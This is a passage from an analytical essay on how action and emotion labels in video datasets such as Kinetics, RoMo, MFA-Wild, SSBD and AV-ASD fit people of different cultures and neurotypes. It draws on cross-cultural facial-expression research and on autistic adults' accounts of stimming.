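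The builders of a dataset of dives can describe each dive precisely without defining action in general. A missing definition matters more in lists meant to cover everyday life, because readers can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

Gutha also found that dataset papers report less about the people in the videos than about anything else, such as the number of clips, the lighting or the cameras. Some give participants' ages or genders, mostly in medical datasets. Few mention ethnicity or body shape, and none of those gives a breakdown. When authors call a dataset "challenging", they usually mean poor light, cluttered backgrounds or partly hidden bodies, and seldom that people do the same thing in different ways.

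This fits an earlier study of computer vision datasets in general, *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), by Scheuerman and colleagues. In Gutha's summary, they found that dataset authors tend to value efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over openness about their own standpoint, and work on models over work on data. The Kinetics rule of testing a label on 20 clips illustrates the preference for efficiency. It saved money on rejected clips, but a more careful team might have spent some of that money finding out why a label failed. Conferences have encouraged the preference for models. According to Gutha, none of the three conferences listed datasets as a separate topic until 2019 or later.

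Both studies examine what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team could have recruited people of all ages and left that out to save space. Gutha read and coded the papers alone, and searched only for papers containing the phrase "action recognition". The finding that authors rarely discuss who is in their videos is probably reliable because it is based on so many papers, but the thesis can't show how diverse those people are.

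The origin of a list also doesn't show how badly it fits any particular group. "Brushing teeth" is in an American survey, but it describes what people do in Lagos or Osaka just as well, and a committee drawn from 20 countries could still write a bad list. The history of these datasets does give good reason to suspect that their labels fit some groups worse than others, and it suggests checking the labels for young children's play, religious practice, greetings, and the movements of disabled people. To measure the problem, researchers would need to record what members of those groups do and count how often the list has no suitable label.

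### Lists expanded by language models

Newer lists are far longer because language models can easily generate entries. The largest described here belongs to *RoMo* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 800,000 movement sequences extracted from video to train models that animate human figures. The team took its broad categories from a review of earlier datasets, including ActivityNet, then used a language model to generate narrower terms, which people edited and merged. The list has 54 categories, 2,065 subcategories and 28,874 specific actions, about 70 times the 400 in Kinetics.

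A list of that size should have fewer gaps. A language model's training text covers bowing, dhol playing and walking frames, so the model can suggest them without anyone filming them first. But the people who edit the list can spot duplicates more easily than omissions. The model's suggestions also start from categories that earlier builders chose, so it may produce many more kinds of racket sport before any form of stimming. Zhang and colleagues show that their data cover 2,065 subcategories, against 1,277 for a rival dataset. They counted both using their own list, though, so the comparison can't reveal behaviour that the list omits.

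With the longer list, models also make more of the decisions. In RoMo, a language model writes the search queries, and a vision-language model divides each video into actions. For each part of the list, the vision-language model must still choose from a permitted vocabulary, although it has many more options. It can create new labels only for videos from existing datasets that have no place on the list. A wrong label may also be harder to notice, because one of 28,874 phrases will usually sound close to correct.

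Filtering removed about 99% of the 125,000 hours of footage that the team started with. It kept only scenes with one person whose body was mostly visible, which excludes a toddler in a parent's arms or someone walking with a carer's help. It also scored each sequence for how much the person moved:

$$S = 0.7\,S_{\text{speed}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{range}}$$

Here *S*<sub>speed</sub> is the average speed of the body's joints and *S*<sub>range</sub> is the average distance between the extremes of each joint's path. The team kept the highest-scoring share of each category, so that fishing was not ranked against acrobatics. Within a category, the rule still favours people who move faster and more widely. A dancer on her feet with a speed score of 0.5 and a range score of 0.8 would get 0.59. A man dancing in a wheelchair, moving mainly his arms, might have scores of 0.2 and 0.4 and get 0.26. The label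 "dance" fits both, but if the cut-off for that category fell between their scores, only the woman's sequence would remain.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that very strict filtering discards subtle movements. They don't report whose movements are discarded, and comparing the rejected sequences by age and disability would be a useful addition to the dataset.

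## Experiments on how culture changes what viewers see

Researchers can test whether labels fit some people worse than others by showing the same material to viewers from different cultures and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments use faces and six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous from the 1970s on: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. AICA-Bench gives models the same six, with "joy" in place of "happiness".

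In the usual test, people look at a photograph of a posed face and pick the best match from a list of emotion words. Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time, according to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading critic of the idea that such expressions are universal. She reports that rates are lower in eastern cultures but still high enough that many researchers treat universality as settled. She argues, however, that the evidence weakens when experimenters change the task.

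### Sorting faces without a list

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, asked participants to sort faces instead of choosing emotions from a list. The participants were Himba people, who herd goats and cattle in north-western Namibia, and visitors to a science museum in Boston. The 36 photographs showed six African Americans, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Participants sorted them into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. Half of each group sorted freely, while the other half repeatedly heard the six category names in their own language. The analysis covered 54 Himba participants and 67 Americans.

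After the free sort, participants described their piles in their own words:

| Average number of descriptions per person | US | Himba |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, such as "sadness" | 4.45 | 0.81 |
| Other mental states, such as "surprise" or "concern" | 2.32 | 0.69 |
| Physical actions, such as "laughing" or "looking at something" | 0.84 | 2.38 |

The Americans mostly gave meaning labels and the Himba mostly gave something close to form labels, although the instructions asked both groups to sort by feeling.

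Both groups put the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed faces together. The Himba participants did not separate scowling, pouting and nose-wrinkling faces. The Americans also mixed pouting with nose-wrinkling unless they had heard the category names. Hearing the names made much less difference to how the Himba sorted the faces. Gendron and colleagues found that 67% of the photographs sorted by the Americans ended up in a pile dominated by their intended emotion, compared with 50% for the Himba.

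Some of that gap may come from the task, since sorting photographs is more familiar in Boston. The team had to repeat the instructions to fewer than a quarter of the Himba participants, who began by sorting the pictures by person. But unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain why the Himba described actions where the Americans described feelings. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two later studies in northern Tanzania, which likewise found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in faces.

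The American results also suggest that giving annotators a list of words can produce some of the agreement that dataset builders later take as evidence for the list. The effect was small in this experiment. Across both cultures, hearing the words raised the share of consistently sorted photographs from 54% to 59%, an increase that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

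### Fear in Madrid, threat in the Trobriand Islands

People in the Trobriand Islands, about 200 kilometres east of mainland Papua New Guinea, have had relatively little exposure to Western images. For *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (2016), Crivelli, Russell and colleagues asked 72 islanders aged 9 to 15 to point to the face that matched a word. Half heard words for emotions and half heard words for social motives, such as "threat". They could choose one of six faces, or say that the right face was missing or that they didn't know.

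Everyone chose the smile for happiness, and 53% chose the pout for sadness. For anger, only 6% chose the scowl, while 56% chose a gasping face with wide eyes and an open mouth, which Western viewers usually read as fear. For threat, 69% chose the gasping face.

The researchers had not expected this, so they ran another experiment, asking 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish teenagers which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face, while the reported odds imply that about 7% of the Spaniards did. The Spaniards chose the scowl most often, at 47%, compared with 16% of the Trobrianders.

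Annotators in Madrid might well label the attacker in a video of a Trobriand quarrel as frightened. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because it tested how Trobrianders read still photographs of white Western faces, not how their own faces look in a fight. However, Crivelli and colleagues cite observers who have seen wide-eyed, gasping threats during real confrontations in several small-scale societies.

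Participants associated the gasping face with fear as well as threat. In the earlier experiment, 39% of those who heard emotion words chose it for "fear", more than chose any other face. Suttie (2017) reports that the psychologist Disa Sauter questioned how consistent Crivelli's findings are across papers. Another psychologist, Jessica Tracy, pointed to the many studies that support universality, and to her own finding that people blind from birth can produce a display of pride. Her finding is strong evidence that people don't have to learn every display by watching others, but a shared display of pride is compatible with disagreement about a gasp.

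### Building expressions from random movements

Photographs limit an experiment to expressions that the researchers already had in mind. Rachael Jack and colleagues at Glasgow avoided this by animating faces with random combinations of muscle movements. The University of Glasgow's *Darwin was wrong* (2012) describes how 15 Western and 15 East Asian participants viewed 4,800 animations, sorted them by the six emotions and rated their intensity. The team used these responses to find which movements each group associated with each emotion.

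Western participants associated each emotion with its own set of facial movements. East Asian participants associated emotions with less distinct sets and relied on early movements of the eyes to judge intensity. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* adds that Western participants generally took more information from the mouth and lower face, and East Asian participants from the eyes and upper face.

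The university announced that its researchers had "refuted" the belief in six universal expressions. A post in *Discover* accepted that there were "some surprising cultural differences" but objected to the "overblown rhetoric". The objection is fair, because thirty people took part and the method measures what viewers expect an expression to look like. That may differ from the faces people make. Both groups also sorted the faces by the same six emotions. If East Asian participants would naturally divide feelings differently, some of the overlap could come from that list of six.

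Later experiments therefore used other categories. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, Jack's group modelled more than 60 emotions in Western European and East Asian participants. *Distinct facial expressions represent pain and pleasure across cultures* used a similar method for physical pain and orgasm. Westerners and East Asians expected much the same face for pain, with lowered brows, raised cheeks, a wrinkled nose and a stretched mouth. For orgasm, Westerners expected wide-open eyes and a vertically stretched mouth, while East Asians expected a smile. The influence of culture thus seems to vary by category, so a single verdict on whether expressions are universal would be little help in writing a list of labels.

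### Six million videos and one group of raters

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner et al., 2020) is the largest study on the universalist side. It used neural networks to examine 6 million videos from 144 countries. One network labelled the facial expressions, and others identified the context, such as a wedding or a sports match. The study did not ask viewers in different countries to interpret anything.

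For each of 12 world regions, the team calculated how strongly each of 16 expressions was associated with each context. These patterns were 70% preserved across regions. For example, expressions labelled "awe" were more common in videos with fireworks, and "triumph" in videos of sport. Cowen and Prasad (2021) add in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

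A network that identifies contexts from the picture might use people's faces as a clue, which would make faces and contexts appear linked even if they were not. To check for this, the team repeated the analysis on half of the videos with a network that used only titles and descriptions. The pattern remained, though it was somewhat weaker.

The expression network learned from raters in a single country. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that English-speaking raters in India made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long. That is about 1.5 ratings per clip, too few to show much about where the raters disagreed. Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture* says the raters saw a list of 31 labels beforehand. Cowen and Prasad instead give 28 categories and write that the raters had no training, examples or definitions.

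Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, called its use of video and context "absolutely a step forward". She objected, though, that the raters all came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". Cowen and Prasad tested the network on a separate set of images and found that it performed consistently across demographic groups. But that set used similar expression labels, so the test could not show whether the labels were right for everyone.

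Suppose football fans in one country bare their teeth in joy and fans in another do so in anger at the referee. The network could label both faces "triumph", which would make the two countries look alike. Cowen acknowledged a similar possibility and told Scientific American that the team was not claiming to infer what people feel. The study is good evidence that people in many countries make similar faces on similar occasions, but it does not show that viewers in those countries would choose the same label.

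### From a face to a feeling

Viewers everywhere could agree that a scowl means anger and still all be wrong about a particular scowling person. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on both the faces people make and how others interpret them. Two of its tests were reliability and specificity. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people seldom scowl for other reasons.

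Both properties affect how often a label is correct. In an invented set of clips, people are angry in 10%. They scowl in 30% of the clips where they are angry and in 5% of the rest, perhaps because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. The share of scowling people who are angry is then

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.03}{0.075} = 0.4$$

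If an annotator labelled every scowl "angry", 60% of those labels would be wrong, even though scowls are six times as common among angry people as among everyone else. The annotator would also miss the 70% of angry people who don't scowl.

An article in *Scientific American* describes the review as support for researchers who think expressions vary too much for there to be a standard face. It also notes that researchers in Ekman's camp accept considerable variation. Keltner, who worked with Cowen, argued in a reply to Barrett that Darwin had claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. Both sides therefore expect some commonality and some variation. An above-chance result in a matching task doesn't show how often a given label would be wrong, which is what matters for annotation.

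### Bodies, voices and attention

Fewer of these experiments study the body than the face. For *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures* (2017), Parkinson, Walker and Wheatley filmed people in a remote Kreung village in Cambodia portraying five emotions through movement. American viewers matched the videos with the intended labels more often than chance. This supports the universalists, because the two groups had no common culture to learn the signals from. But the villagers were trying to convey an emotion, which people in ordinary video usually are not. Guessing among five options would also be right 20% of the time, so viewers could beat chance and still make many errors.

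The Trobrianders' *katugogova* is a high, undulating scream that people use as a threat before fights between clans or villages. Crivelli and colleagues note that it can also announce very good news, and that listeners need the context to tell which. The form label "screaming" would be correct in both cases, but "threatening" would be correct only before a fight.

Culture may also affect how well people understand those whose minds work differently from their own. *New research challenges Western assumptions about autistic social cognition* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which participants watched animations that other people had made to represent particular words. Non-autistic British adults understood the animations less well when the makers were autistic. In Japan, autistic and non-autistic viewers understood animations by autistic people equally well. Although the first result compares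 makers and the second compares viewers, they give some reason to doubt that findings about British viewers hold everywhere.

Labels for attention can be wrong even when everyone agrees on what is visible. In an invented home video, a two-year-old girl spends a full minute working at the lid of a jar while also following what her older brother is doing. An annotator must record one focus of attention for each of the twelve five-second intervals, based on where she is looking. She looks at her brother in seven intervals and at the jar in five.

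| Coding rule | Attending to the jar | Attending to her brother |
|---|---|---|
| One focus per interval | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| As many as apply | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

If the taxonomy defines "distracted" as attending to the task less than half the time, the girl is distracted under the one-focus rule and fully attentive under the other. As with the microphone rule, more annotators would not help. The one-focus rule also makes steady attention to two things look like repeated switching, because annotators must record each glance up as a shift of attention away from the jar.

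This taxonomy gap would become a cultural bias if families in some places encourage children to follow several things at once while families elsewhere teach them to concentrate on one. A dataset coded under a rule that allows only one focus of attention would then show the first group as less attentive, and the labels would not show that the rule caused the difference. Researchers could test for this by coding the same videos under that rule and under one that allows several focuses, then checking whether the gap between the groups changes.

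### Annotators from the same culture as the clips

One remedy is to hire annotators who know the culture they are watching. Javadi and Lim (2021), in *The Many Faces of Anger*, tried this with MFA-Wild, a dataset of 97 Persian and 104 North American clips, each up to ten seconds long. They recruited ten annotators for each culture, all living in Canada, and those labelling the Persian clips had to be fluent in Farsi. Five annotators labelled each clip, without sound. They could choose one or more of "annoyed", "anger", "furious", "hatred", "contemptuous" and "disgusted", or answer "none".

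Javadi and Lim measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but also works when annotators may choose several labels. Alpha was 0.252 for the North American clips and 0.076 for the Persian clips, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. Annotators of the Persian clips therefore disagreed roughly 92% as much as if they had labelled at random, even though they knew the culture.

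Persian anger may be harder to read, or the English labels may not fit it, but several other things differed between the groups. All the Persian clips came from films and television series, while the North American ones included talk shows, reality television and video diaries. Persian speakers had to use English emotion words, which Javadi and Lim suspect had less emotional force for them. Some labels were also much more common than others, which can distort alpha. Most importantly, no clip went to both groups. If both groups had labelled all 201 clips, the researchers could have separated the effect of the viewer's culture from that of the material.

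The label "disgust" covered different things in the two sets of clips. It mostly meant reactions to food in the North American clips and disgust at other people in the Persian ones, where annotators were less confident about it. They also tended to choose it together with hatred and contempt, which the North American annotators tended not to do. Javadi and Lim suggest separating physical from social disgust. They avoided the problem by removing the label before training their classifiers, so the resulting models cannot recognise either kind.

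Labels for visible movement caused less disagreement. One researcher from each culture reviewed all the clips for signals such as raised brows and crossed arms, and they agreed on over 90% of the videos. This figure isn't directly comparable with alpha, and two researchers on the same project may agree more readily than ten strangers. Still, this review is the only part of MFA-Wild in which people from both cultures judged the same clips.

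### Which labels travel

Some labels for a smile apply across cultures better than others. "Smiling" describes a movement, and both Himba and American participants grouped smiling faces together. "Happy" is somewhat less reliable. Every Trobriander in Crivelli's experiment matched it to the smile, but a smile is an easy choice when the other faces are unpleasant or neutral. De Montfort University's *Facial expression expert who spent over a year living with tropical islanders* describes the link between smiles and happiness as only moderate among Trobrianders and the Mwani of Mozambique. Labels for character are the least reliable. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that Westerners commonly associate a broad smile with competence and intelligence, while people in some eastern societies may associate it with naivety or incompetence.

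In a later review of work in small-scale societies, Gendron and co-authors propose that people across cultures may sort faces by pleasure and displeasure, but not by specific emotions such as fear. If so, "distressed" would be a safer label than "angry", "afraid" or "disgusted" for a clip from an unfamiliar place. The specific label "in pain" may be an exception, but the evidence for it covers only two broad cultural groups.

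Meaning labels are likely to be more accurate when the annotators share the culture of the people on screen. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* cites a meta-analysis in which people recognised expressions more accurately in members of their own cultural group. The low agreement on MFA-Wild's Persian clips suggests that even these annotators will often disagree, especially about distinctions between negative emotions.

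Form labels are the safest choice for clips from many countries, but annotators may not give them even when asked. In one experiment in *Relativity in the perception of emotion across cultures*, a dissertation on the Himba research, the instructions directed American participants towards behaviour, emotions or mental states more broadly, but this hardly changed how they perceived the faces. American annotators told to record only movement may therefore still see anger in a scowl, and a project that wants "brows lowered" would do better to include those words in its list of labels.

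## How autistic and other neurodivergent behaviour is labelled

Rajagopalan, Dhall and Goecke (2013) presented the Self-Stimulatory Behaviour Dataset (SSBD) in *Self-Stimulatory Behaviours in the Wild for Autism Diagnosis*. Its three categories, "arm flapping", "head banging" and "spinning", are named for the form of the movement, but they were chosen because clinicians commonly use these kinds of stimming as evidence of autism. Labelling a boy's movement "arm flapping" in this dataset therefore implies both that he is flapping his arms and that the flapping is a sign of autism, although a viewer can confirm only the first from the clip.

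### Datasets built for diagnosis

SSBD has 75 videos, averaging about 90 seconds, that parents or carers posted on public websites. Researchers who reused the videos added their own interpretations. *Language-Assisted Deep Learning for Autistic Behaviors Recognition* (2022) says autistic children flap their arms when they "cannot normally communicate" with people around them or have "excessive energy". *Classification of Abnormal Hand Movement for Aiding in Autism Detection* (2021), which also draws on SSBD, calls the movement abnormal in its title.

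The children had little say in how these recordings were used. *Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification* (2026), another paper that uses SSBD, notes that parents or carers consented to post the recordings online and that the research needed no review board approval. But a parent who posts a video for other parents to see has not obviously agreed to its use in diagnostic software. A child filmed at five in 2013 would now be about 18. By 2022, the *Language-Assisted Deep Learning* team could obtain only 59 of the 75 videos. Links fail for many reasons, including families taking videos down.

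Lokegaonkar, Jaisankar and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing SSBD+ Dataset with a Convolutional Pipeline for detecting Self-Stimulatory Behaviours*, added 35 videos and a "no-class" label for moments without any of the three movements. They found the new videos with searches such as "Headbanging autism actions in children". Such searches are unlikely to find non-autistic children who flap with excitement, so a model trained on the results would have few examples of them. The "no-class" label also combines "other" with "no action", because a child humming and rocking would get the same label as a child sitting still.

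AV-ASD is larger and includes sound. Deng, Kosloski and colleagues (2024), in *Hear Me, See Me, Understand Me*, collected its 928 clips from YouTube and Facebook. They took their categories from the DSM (the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual), a screening questionnaire for toddlers, and two earlier datasets, including SSBD. The nine categories include "object lining-up", "aggressive behavior" and "absence or avoidance of eye contact". A tenth, "Background", covers everything else. Student volunteers looked for signs of autistic behaviour and marked the most significant one. A speech pathologist then labelled the clips again and could give each clip several labels.

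Two other datasets use broader labels. *Towards Automatic Screening of Typical and Atypical Behaviors in Children With Autism* (Cook, Mandal and colleagues, 2019) divides the clips in its YouTube ASD Database into 35 "atypical" and 33 "typical (normal)". *A Novel Dataset for Video-Based Neurodivergent Classification Leveraging Extra-Stimulatory Behavior* (Serna-Aguilera, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Video ASD dataset, in which videos of people reacting to tastes and smells are each labelled yes or no for autism.

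| Dataset | Who labelled the clips | What the comparison clips show |
|---|---|---|
| SSBD+ | Medical experts at an autism centre in Bengaluru (for the 35 added videos) | Moments without flapping, head banging or spinning |
| AV-ASD | Six students from the US, China and India, then a US speech pathologist | Moments with none of the nine listed behaviours |
| YouTube ASD Database | The researchers, working with an autism assessment centre and using the uploaders' captions | Children whose movements the researchers considered normal |
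| Video ASD | Not stated | People without an autism diagnosis |

None of these accounts of the labelling mentions an autistic annotator or an autistic person helping to choose the categories. Deng and colleagues do call people "autistic" instead of "people with autism" because most autistic self-advocates prefer it, but their list of behaviours comes from clinical sources.

### What a model can learn from these labels

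The "typical" clips used for comparison largely determine what a model learns. Cook and colleagues tracked each child's shoulders, elbows and wrists, and measured rhythm by comparing the record of a joint's movement with delayed copies of itself. A close match at a delay of half a second means the child is repeating a movement twice a second. The "atypical" clips tended to be more rhythmic. But children also move rhythmically when they play a drum or bounce a ball. Unless the "typical" clips include enough of these activities, a classifier could learn that rhythm itself is atypical.

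The labels in Video ASD record whether the participant is autistic, so a video of an autistic participant gets a "yes" whether he grimaces at a smell or sits still. Serna-Aguilera and colleagues also discarded frames in which the head was turned more than ten degrees from straight ahead, because movement made the data noisy. They acknowledge that such frames contain critical information. If some participants turned away from an unpleasant smell, the filter would have removed the reaction that the dataset was meant to capture. The model classified about 81% of the test videos correctly, but that figure doesn't show which behaviour, if any, the model relied on.

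The labels in AV-ASD vary in how much interpretation they require. Deng and colleagues scored their best model with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and reaches 100 when there are neither. The model scored 86 on "object lining-up" but 35 on "hyper- or hyporeactivity to sensory input". A viewer can see a row of toy cars but has to infer that a sound is too loud for somebody. The gap is consistent with the idea that form labels are easier to learn, but the higher score is uncertain because only 42 clips in the whole dataset showed objects in a line.

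Deng and colleagues also wanted a model that could explain its answers. They first gave a vision-language model the correct labels and prompted it to justify them. In one example, the model received frames from a clip, a caption describing a woman speaking while a baby cried, and a transcript containing only the word "open", repeated six times. The labels included "non-typical language" and "absence or avoidance of eye contact". The model generated the explanation that crying could be a sign of distress, "a common behavior in children with autism", and that the woman might not be making eye contact with the baby.

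Babies cry whether or not they are autistic, and the woman's gaze is no evidence about the baby. The pathologist who labelled the clip may have had better reasons, but the model was given only the label and a few details to fit to it. The team then used explanations like this to train a model to give reasons without being given the labels first, which could teach it to find signs of autism in ordinary behaviour.

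### What autistic adults say about stimming

For *'People should be allowed to do what they like'* (2019), Kapp, Steward and colleagues asked 31 autistic adults in England why they stim. Two of the researchers are autistic. Most participants described stimming as comfortable or calming. They said it helped them cope with noise, crowds, racing thoughts or uncontainable emotions, including pleasant ones. One participant, Rebecca, called it "a release of any high emotion".

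Several people flapped their hands both when they were happy and when they were distressed. Two of them, Alana and Ethan, said that they held their arms out and their hands open, as if waving, when they were happy, and kept their hands lower and closer to the body when they were upset. Sally flapped deliberately in crowded lifts to prevent panic attacks. A label such as "arms out, hands open" would preserve more of this information than "arm flapping", but annotators could not use two people's habits to interpret everyone's movements.

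Suppose a video shows an autistic girl flapping her hands beside a fish tank in a shop. A clinician might record a symptom, her father might see delight, and the girl might say that flapping keeps the delight from becoming too much. All three could be right, because a diagnosis describes a pattern over years, delight is what she feels at that moment, and regulation is the movement's effect. An annotator who could choose only one of "symptom", "happy" and "self-soothing" would then leave out two correct labels. The same movement might instead express distress if the shop were unbearably loud.

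A short clip can leave out what set off a movement. *Towards a concept of embodied autonomy* describes a hypothetical autistic patient, Seb, who waits 45 minutes in a noisy surgery before a hurried doctor presses him for a decision. He starts flapping one arm, and his movements become more emphatic when the doctor presses him again. An annotator who saw only the last ten seconds might label him "agitated" or "refusing treatment" without knowing that the doctor had been pressing him.

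Participants in Kapp and colleagues' study also described stims for which SSBD has no category, including finger flicking, muttering and whistling. Alex rolls his wheelchair quickly back and forth. Max closed his eyes during his interview to concentrate, which an annotator using AV-ASD's list might label "absence or avoidance of eye contact". Many participants had learned to hide their stims or replace them with something more acceptable, and Ethan had taken up dancing and tennis. A list based on children's most conspicuous movements would therefore miss much of what autistic adults do.

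The interviews show that the same movement can have different meanings, but not how often it has each one. None of the participants had a severe intellectual disability or minimal speech, and Kapp and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to children or to people outside the United Kingdom. The children in the video datasets might give different accounts if they were able to. Still, the paper cites an earlier online survey of 100 autistic adults that had similar results. Of those surveyed, 72% said they stimmed to reduce anxiety and 80% generally or sometimes enjoyed it, yet 72% had been told not to do it.

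### How non-autistic viewers read autistic people

Researchers usually struggle to tell whether an annotator has misread somebody, because nobody has an independent record of what happened. Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016), in *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism*, solved this problem by creating the events they filmed. They secretly filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic young men and boys while a researcher told them a joke, kept them waiting, described a run of mishaps or paid them compliments. The participants learned about the filming afterwards and agreed to the use of the videos. Thirty non-autistic adults then watched silent clips, about seven seconds long, and chose which of the four events had taken place.

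The viewers did worse with autistic people's reactions to waiting, the mishaps and the compliments, but not with reactions to the joke. A different group of viewers rated the autistic people as being as expressive as the non-autistic people, except when receiving compliments, so the autistic people were not simply less expressive. A further 20 viewers described the clips in their own words and mentioned thoughts and feelings more often for the autistic people. Non-autistic viewers may therefore offer more meaning labels for the people they understand less well. The effect was modest, and only five people from each group experienced each event, so a few unusual reactions could have influenced the results.

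In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015) found a much smaller difference with posed photographs. Autistic and non-autistic adults tried to show six emotions, and viewers picked one of six words for each face. Viewers recognised 54% of the non-autistic expressions and 51% of the autistic ones. They were about equally confident in both cases. This is a problem for a "cannot tell" option, because annotators who don't realise they are misreading somebody have no reason to choose it. However, a gap of only three percentage points is unlikely to produce a large difference in confidence.

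Viewers also judge character from very little. Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017), in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, report three studies of first impressions. In the largest, 214 students judged ten-second extracts from mock audition tapes by 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults, without knowing that anyone was autistic. Across ten ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, the autistic adults averaged 1.46 and the others 1.76. The gap appeared in silent video, sound alone and a still image, but disappeared when students read a transcript, so the speakers' words were evidently not what put the students off.

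The largest difference was in awkwardness, and the students did not judge the autistic speakers to be significantly less intelligent or trustworthy. In another study, viewers saw ten photographs of each person, and their impressions did not improve with repetition. An annotator who forms a bad impression of someone's manner is therefore unlikely to correct it by looking at more frames.

Transcripts do not always remove the bias. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* cites research in which non-autistic children aged six to nine were less keen to befriend autistic children even when judging only transcribed speech.

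Viewers may dislike people partly because they find them hard to read. In *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019) showed Sheppard's clips to new viewers, who gave more favourable ratings to people whose reactions were easier to interpret, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.63. This held whether or not the person on screen was autistic. But a correlation can't establish that misreading causes the dislike, and Alkhaldi and colleagues say other explanations are possible.

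### The double empathy problem

In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they experience the world differently. He called this the "double empathy problem". Researchers had mostly attributed the trouble to autistic people's difficulty in reading others. If Milton is right, non-autistic people would also misread autistic people, and many researchers have inferred that autistic people would understand one another better.

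There is reasonable evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Besides Sheppard's results, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) concluded that some of autistic people's communication problems may arise because other people fail to infer their mental states. But the pattern is not consistent. Brewer and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-autistic judges recognised anger better in autistic faces than in non-autistic ones, but recognised happiness less well.

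The evidence that autistic people understand each other better is weaker. In Brewer's experiment, autistic viewers recognised autistic expressions no better than non-autistic viewers did, and they were worse at recognising anger, whoever was posing. Brewer and colleagues conclude that unusual expressions vary from one autistic person to another instead of forming a shared code. Six autistic viewers who saw photographs of themselves recognised 63% of their own expressions but 50% of other autistic people's. This result fits the conclusion, but six people are very few, and posing an emotion such as disgust for a camera may have little to do with how someone shows it in everyday life.

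Cross-neurotype studies, which compare pairs of people who share a neurotype with pairs who don't, have had mixed results. In *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, autistic adults did not report particular difficulty reading other autistic people, but considered themselves poor at reading non-autistic people. This supports Milton's account, but the study measured people's beliefs about their ability, which may be wrong. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, observers rated people as more intelligent when their conversation partner was non-autistic, but as less awkward when the partner was autistic. Annotators' opinions of one person in a clip may therefore depend on who else is in it.

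Who should label the clips depends on whether autistic people share ways of expressing themselves. If they do, autistic annotators should be better than non-autistic annotators at interpreting an autistic stranger. If the expressions are individual, a parent, a friend or the person in the clip would be a better source. Autistic annotators could help in either case, because they may be more likely to recognise closed eyes as concentration and to notice that a list of labels has no word for an important behaviour.

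### The case for clinical labels

Clinicians have good reasons to want a shared list of signs. Deng and colleagues cite a worldwide average age at diagnosis of about five, and early support can help children with language and everyday skills. Common definitions also let clinics compare patients and test treatments. Some movements are dangerous, and a carer needs to know that a child is hitting his head against a wall, whatever the child feels at the time.

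The autistic adults in Kapp and colleagues' study generally did not want to keep stims that hurt them, and they mostly wanted to avoid harming others. But they objected to treatment that tries to stop harmless stimming. Labels could reflect this distinction by recording contact and injury separately, so that "strikes head on wall" would not share a category with a head movement that touches nothing.

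*A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful clinical design covered here, which separates describing behaviour from interpreting it. The design was tested on home videos of 43 children aged two to four, 12 of them autistic. A vision-language model lists what happens in each video, with times, including typical behaviour such as pointing to share something. It may record that a child failed to respond only if an adult had first called the child's name or approached the child in some other way. A second model, which is not given the video, then gives less weight to behaviour that is common at the child's age, such as playing alone before about three and a half.

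Finally, a fixed formula adds up the evidence. Each behaviour has a weight

$$w = \ln \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

where sensitivity is the share of autistic children who show the behaviour, and 1 − specificity is the share of other children who show it. A clear repetitive movement such as flapping has a weight of 1.838, which means that the team assumes it is about 6.3 times as common in autistic children. The threshold for "high risk" is 1.8, so one clear instance is enough by itself. If the second model judges the movement common for the child's age, it counts for a quarter as much, or 0.46, well below the 1.5 needed for a positive result.

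What a flap shows about a child also depends on who is in front of the camera. Multiplying the odds of autism before the observation by 6.3 gives the odds after it:

| Group | Odds before | Odds after one clear repetitive movement | Probability of autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 43 children in the study | 12 to 31 | 2.43 to 1 | 71% |
| A population where 1 child in 100 is autistic | 1 to 99 | 0.063 to 1 | 6% |

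The calculation assumes that the ratio of 6.3 is correct and holds in both groups, but it shows how a label can be useful in a clinic and misleading in a general video dataset. Li and colleagues intend their system for children already flagged by a parent questionnaire, and warn that its positive results would be much less reliable in the general population.

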